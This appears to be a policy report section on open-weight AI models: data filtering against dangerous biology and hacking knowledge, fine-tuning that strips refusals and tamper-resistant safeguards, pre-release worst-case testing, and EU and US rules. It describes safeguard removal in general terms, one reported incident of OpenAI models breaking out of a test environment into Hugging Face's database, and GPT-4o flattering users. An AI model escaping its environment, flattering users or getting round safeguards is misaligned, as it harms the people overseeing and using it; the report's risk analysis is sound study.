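4. How skilled the fine-tuner must be. Someone making a style adapter can follow a tutorial and see at a glance whether the pictures look right. Someone with no scientific training can't tell whether a model's technical answers are correct.

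None of the four obstacles does much to stop someone from imitating an artist's style, because a few dozen public images, a capable base model and a tutorial are enough. The same is true of imitating a face, as the deepfake adapters on Civitai showed. But a fine-tuner has to overcome all four obstacles, so filtering can still prevent other kinds of misuse if just one of them is hard to overcome.

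Misuse of modified image models is already common. Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding.

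### Language models that never read about dangerous biology

The most thorough test of filtering concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and, for the others, removed documents on biological subjects that could aid both harm and legitimate research.

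Their filter first searched for specialist terms and kept the documents that contained too few to raise concern, about 92% of the pretraining data. A strict version discarded the rest. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that went into training, so the added computation gives a developer little reason to skip it.

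O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using a public set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. Models can do well on such questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

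The researchers found that, outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the strict filter removed more than 8% of all documents, many of them harmless, so it may have had subtler effects that these tests missed.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining withstood.

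The researchers also fine-tuned the models on text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest added safeguards, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. The same fine-tuning had no effect on what the filtered models knew.

The same difference matters for novels, where fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf brought out text that alignment had only hidden. The missing test is of a base model never trained on the books. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, although it tested facts rather than exact wording. Its results suggest that unrelated fine-tuning can't bring out what a model never learned, so the fine-tuner has to supply the material.

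### What it would cost to undo the filtering

Three hundred million tokens is a hundred times as much training as the three passes over one novelist's books, but only about 1/1,800 of what these models processed in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50, and less than $100. They treat 300 million tokens as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models withstood. The computing is affordable either way, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge when they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more for very little.

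Larger models cost more to fine-tune. Thinking Machines charges $32 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would cost about $9,600. That would deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group.

Getting suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the fine-tuner already has the text and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, because the harmless question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. The inference is loose, since much of that money presumably paid for writing and checking questions, which a fine-tuner wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues also say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects training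 results. But even if the true figure were a tenth of their estimate, the data would cost many times more than the computing. By contrast, the data and computing needed to fine-tune a model on an artist's style cost almost nothing.

### Where ignorance stops helping

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on their biology questions. This matters because many models can now search the web. The researchers argue that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single passage, but less so for a long technical literature that a beginner couldn't follow without help. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use passages in the prompt, but none of the defences withstood every attack the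 researchers tried.

The researchers also tried to go further than leaving material out by training models on false biology. This did little to suppress the knowledge they were measuring, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak by current standards, handled only text and weren't trained as chatbots. A more capable model might use the science left in its training data to work out more of what was removed. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, since language models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document states. The fine-tuning tests show only that the methods the researchers tried didn't work within a certain budget, and a more skilled attacker might find a better method.

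How well filtering works also seems to depend on what the developer leaves out. Other researchers have removed abusive language and similar material from training data, but this did not consistently make the models harder to turn to abuse. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because being abusive takes no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. This fits the evidence from copyright. A model can learn a painter's way of applying colour from a few examples, because it is more like a manner of speaking than a fact. The exact wording of a novel is more like a fact, since a model can't produce it without having been trained on it.

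### Can a safeguard survive fine-tuning?

Most developers of open models would rather add safeguards to a finished model than filter its training data, because filtering means repeating the most expensive part of training whenever they find something else they should have left out. They usually train the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning easily removes these refusals, and according to Casper and colleagues, people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

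Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards last through later fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose and adjusts the weights so that the simulated fine-tuning achieves less. The developer also trains the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful. The aim is to slow harmful fine-tuning without preventing harmless fine-tuning.

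Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a well-known version of this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They applied it to both dangerous knowledge and refusals, and described it as the first method to hold up under the attacks in their evaluation. They concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

O'Brien and colleagues, however, cite two outside evaluations, by different teams, which found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning. The protected models also wrote less fluently and got worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison partly for these reasons and partly because it takes a lot of computing. They also report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo the tamper-resistant methods available in 2025. A later evaluation, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses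 are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), reached a similar conclusion.

The gap between developers' results and outsiders' results is unsurprising, because training against simulated attacks prepares a model for the attacks its developer thought of, and an outsider can try others. Researchers have also tested their defences in different ways, which makes the published results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by applying a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences.

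Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. By that standard, filtering is the best method so far. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results across a range of attacks by combining it with circuit breaking.

### Models of genomes and proteins

Filtering has been less durable in models trained on biological sequences than in those trained on text. These models learn from the order of units in DNA or proteins, much as a language model learns from the order of words. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, including people.

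Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to see how quickly it could learn to predict viral sequences left out of its original training. After less than one GPU hour, it predicted the sequences of viruses closely related to those in the fine-tuning data about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. For more distantly related viruses, much longer training brought a partial improvement in one case and no significant improvement in another.

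The researchers also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the average rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 29 GPU hours, close to the score of a model trained without such a filter. Those hours would cost roughly $60 to $120, so the filter was cheap to undo. But 0.164 is still weak agreement, and the result doesn't show that the restored model would be much help to someone trying to design a virus.

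Wei and colleagues found that, even before any fine-tuning, Evo 2's internal representations contained useful information about the viruses excluded from its training data. All living things and viruses use much the same genetic code, so a model can learn a good deal about one group from the others.

Wei and colleagues had no version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so they couldn't measure the filter's exact effect. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison with protein models, training filtered and unfiltered versions at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins had a larger effect at larger sizes, mostly on viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

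Fine-tuning then restored the lost performance at every size. Larger models needed more computation, but even the largest took only 12 to 20 H100 hours, or about $80 at most. That was between 0.2% and 0.5% of the computation used to pretrain it, as estimated by the 6ND rule. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

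The main difference from *Deep Ignorance* is probably the data. The omitted sequences are public and in a standard format, so the fine-tuner doesn't have to judge which paragraphs of a paper matter or whether an author is right. In that respect they are like a folder of an illustrator's pictures. The fine-tuner would still need expertise to use the model's predictions, but that obstacle is outside the model.

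Based on the published studies, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts better when developers leave out an entire field of science or engineering than when they leave out a narrow topic or a simple habit. The details of the filtering also matter, and it was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model. Developers seldom publish how much they removed or how they chose it, so it is hard to say why one filter works and another doesn't.

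### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is harder to prevent by filtering because it relies on skills that developers want their models to have. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program knows most of what they need to exploit it. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to a useful one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare measurement of this when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

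According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company noticed the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during this additional training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

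The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The additional training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The effect looks larger if we count failures, because the share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved about four in five tasks, which makes it a capable hacking tool.

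Most of the improvement apparently came from the model getting better at programming in general. Moonshot also started from K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still there. Filtering from the start of pretraining, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have done more. It might also have made the model worse at writing secure software, which a company that sells a programming model would be reluctant to accept.

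According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It didn't promise a model that couldn't hack. The released model scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, while the version trained with the security material scored above it. So on this test, removing the material kept Moonshot from releasing a stronger hacking model than DeepSeek's. Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro also trails commercial models that have been available for at least three months. But Moonshot's standard allows each new open model to get better at hacking as the best models do.

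The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had assessed the earlier model in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The institutes used different tests from Moonshot's, so it is a coincidence that 32.2% is close to 33.3%. Their figures confirm that K3 was well behind the leading models at the time, which makes the jump to 81% on Moonshot's test more striking.

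Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Within a week, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model refused almost all direct requests for help with attacks, but its refusals were easy to get around.

Refusals are a separate safeguard from filtering, so that result doesn't measure how easily fine-tuning could restore the 9.5 points Moonshot removed. But few people would have much reason to try, because the released model already solves 81% of the tasks. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. The filter does little to separate defence from attack, because the remaining ability is useful for both.

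## How should cheap fine-tuning affect decisions to release weights?

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, so it has to judge beforehand what other people could cheaply turn the model into. For dangerous abilities, this irreversibility is a strong reason to fine-tune the model for misuse before release and test what it can do. Irreversibility is a much weaker reason to withhold a model over copyright, because people can already download models that learn an artist's style or a famous character.

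Developers can't recall a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight language model it released that August. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and every copy keeps working whatever OpenAI does.

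Nobody, including a government, can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Governments can still restrict access to a model whose weights haven't been released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide.

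### Fine-tuning a model for misuse before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of open models usually measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, although an attacker can train the refusals away. The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

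The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it to get better at biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and at hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. In these competition puzzles, players break into a practice system to find a hidden code.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it led by one point. It roughly matched o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and beat DeepSeek's model there by about 3 to 5 points. The hacking training barely helped, because the model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using tools.

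In biology, OpenAI's "High" risk level means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below "High" in both fields. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add only a little to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI published the weights.

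The comparison was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. The rival open models might also have improved with fine-tuning, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But it may understate how capable gpt-oss could become. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have more time, since the weights will still be available when training methods and data are better. A test before release can't measure the effect of those later improvements.

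Few developers have reported such tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results of this kind. Thinking Machines has since described a test of Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested it on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company found that Inkling gave no help beyond what existing open models already gave. This test was milder than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not training the model to be better at biology or hacking. Its account also gives no scores.

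Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, on the assumption that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak, because malicious users don't need the expertise themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. Tse and colleagues, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before release.

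None of these tests covered copyright, but a developer could run a similar one. The developer could fine-tune the model on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and then measure how much text it reproduces from other writers' books, as Liu and colleagues did with finished models. If the model reproduced long passages, the developer could retrain it or keep it on its own servers. A similar test for style would be less useful because almost any capable model would learn the style.

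### The case for openness

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines or older software. They first ask what the threat is, how serious it already was and what defences existed. They then look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state their assumptions.

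They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary assessments, they thought open models added little risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. For sexual images of real people, they found "considerable marginal risk", largely because of fine-tuning. Making such a picture in Photoshop takes skill, but once someone has published a model fine-tuned to depict a particular woman, anyone can use it. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but still feasible to crack down on models tailored to this abuse.

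The same reasoning favours releasing an image model trained on permissive data. Someone who wants to imitate an illustrator can already fine-tune Stable Diffusion or FLUX, so one more model adds almost nothing to the risk, even if it is cheap to adapt. Withholding it would leave users with fewer alternatives to models trained on unlicensed work.

Much of the benefit of releasing weights also comes from cheap fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A hospital or a small company can't pay that, but it can adapt the finished model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. This lets more companies compete in selling AI products, though it does little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Researchers also benefit because they can study an open model's internal workings and repeat an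 experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models.

Open models can also help defenders. Reed Smith describes an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and into Hugging Face's production database during a test. Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model running on its own infrastructure.

If developers apply the marginal-risk argument repeatedly, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best open model before it. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own method and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risks against the benefits.

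Capabilities have also changed since they assessed software flaws as a low added risk. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete software exploits by itself. The developer rated the model's ability on a par with Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This account comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese AI models with another House committee. The low-risk assessment would need redoing for a model like Zhipu's.

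### The case for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They propose pursuing the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. The possibility of severe harm favours waiting, because a developer can publish a withheld model a few months later but can't undo a release.

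Low fine-tuning costs strengthen this argument by making safeguards in the weights less valuable. The House committees put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees have a reason to stress the danger, since they want American companies to replace Chinese models, but their figure is in line with current fine-tuning prices. Tse and colleagues conclude that the limits for open models should be stricter. A level of ability that is acceptable in a model that a company runs and monitors on its own servers may be too dangerous in a downloadable one.

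Z.AI followed part of this advice with GLM-5.3. The company first let selected security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety tests. Staged release gives defenders time to fix their systems and the developer time to change its mind, but only until the weights are published.

One developer may also gain little time by waiting. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking. If one company holds back, another may soon publish something similar. Even so, a few months could be enough to repair important software, so the estimate supports delaying a release more than permanently refusing it.

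The case for restricting the release of weights is strongest when a single misuse could kill many people and no existing open model could help with it. Copyright infringement meets neither condition. The harm to an illustrator can be serious, but a court can award damages for much of it, and the models that make the infringement possible are already in circulation.

### What each choice leaves the developer able to correct

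| Choice | What the developer can change later | What a cheap fine-tune can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Only future versions | Remove refusals and add styles, characters or skills |
| Release after data filtering | Only future versions | The same, but the fine-tuner must supply the missing material |
| Hosted fine-tuning with screening | Filters, rules and each customer's access | Whatever gets past the screening |
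| No release of weights or fine-tuning | Everything, including whether the model runs at all | Nothing, unless the weights leak |

Developers have to filter training data correctly before they release a model's weights. If they later find pirated novels in the data, they can train the next version without them, but they cannot change the copies people already have. Filtering is still worth the effort for the text of books, though it does little to protect an artist's style.

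Low costs make hosted fine-tuning the most attractive option. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that it offers most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. Screening has limits, since a customer who uploads Virginia Woolf's novels looks harmless. But if a copyright owner shows that a hosted model reproduces a book, the provider can block that text for every customer the same day.

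Reed Smith adds that many closed providers promise to cover customers who are sued over a model's output, usually only if the customers use the built-in filters. Licences for open models typically exclude such responsibility. A company that fine-tunes an open model may also weaken its filters, even by accident.

### A compute threshold that almost no fine-tune reaches

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that July on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

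By the 6ND rule, someone who updates the whole model would need more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. The table applies the test to examples from earlier sections.

| Fine-tuning run | Share of original training | How far below one third |
|---|---|---|
| One novelist's books, three passes, on Inkling | 1/15,000,000 | 5 million times |
| The same books on a 7-billion-parameter model | 1/330,000 | 110,000 times |
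| The Mengert model, in GPU hours | 1/60,000 | 20,000 times |
| 300 million tokens of biology on a filtered model | 1/1,800 | 600 times |
| 190,000 books on a 7-billion-parameter model | 1/53 | 18 times |
| The update to the smaller Apertus model | 27% | 1.25 times |

Training a LoRA adapter takes about a third less computation, so it falls even further below the threshold. Training on a library of 190,000 books wouldn't reach the threshold either. The Apertus update cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it also wouldn't have reached the threshold if an outsider had made it.

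A modifier who doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed figure instead. The law firm Freshfields gives that figure as a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, meaning its effects could be felt across the EU market. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, the lower figure comes to about 23,000 H100 hours, or $46,000 to $93,000.

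The threshold spares hobbyists and small firms a lot of paperwork, as intended. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a fine-tune changes. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports cases where fine-tuning on a dataset that wasn't particularly large quickly and materially changed an open model's abilities. The biology example in the table could restore dangerous knowledge using 600 times less computation than the threshold.

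The rule also affects how easily copyright owners can find out what a fine-tuner used. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, but someone who trains an adapter on a living novelist's books doesn't have to. Copyright law still applies to that person, because the guidelines interpret only the AI Act. Even someone whose modification crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

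### Copyright duties and licence terms

The EU AI Act lets developers of open models skip the technical documentation that other providers must prepare, if the licence is genuinely free and open and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, but models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

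A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms, though for models under a free and open-source licence they only need to remind users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited. A fine-tuner can undo the technical steps and ignore the reminder, so for open models the chapter is mainly useful for what it requires before release.

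Some developers go further and forbid infringing uses in the licence. This gives the developer grounds to object, in addition to any rights the copyright owner has. But the developer has little to gain from suing a hobbyist, and the copyright owner usually can't enforce a contract between two other parties. Kapoor and colleagues consider restrictions on use hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Limits on who may use a model have failed too. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but soon anyone who wanted a copy could get one.

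Terms also get lost as people pass models on. Tse and colleagues cite research finding that users who upload modified versions to hosting sites don't reliably keep the original restrictions. Someone who downloads the third version of an adapted model may never see what the first developer prohibited.

Licence terms can still influence companies that operate in public. Civitai, for example, dropped Stability AI's core models from its image generator after Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses in 2025. But Civitai acted without a court order, and the ban didn't concern copyright, so the episode doesn't show that a court would enforce a ban on infringing uses against an individual. Such a clause may be more useful to the developer as evidence that it didn't encourage infringement, since contributory liability in the United States now depends mainly on whether it did.

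### US policy on open weights in 2026

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a study of their risks and benefits that President Biden had ordered. The study concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

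In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the system covers only closed models and explicitly doesn't restrict open ones once they have been released. The government therefore gets up to 30 days to examine closed models but has no such review for open ones, even though open models, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models.

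Most of the American debate now concerns Chinese models. In October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that there was no blanket ban. The administration has since discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In September, Malaysia's The Star reported that members of Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked Congress to keep open models available, partly because they lower costs.

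A stricter policy would face legal and practical problems. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Hedlin notes that most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a limit on American releases would not cover them.
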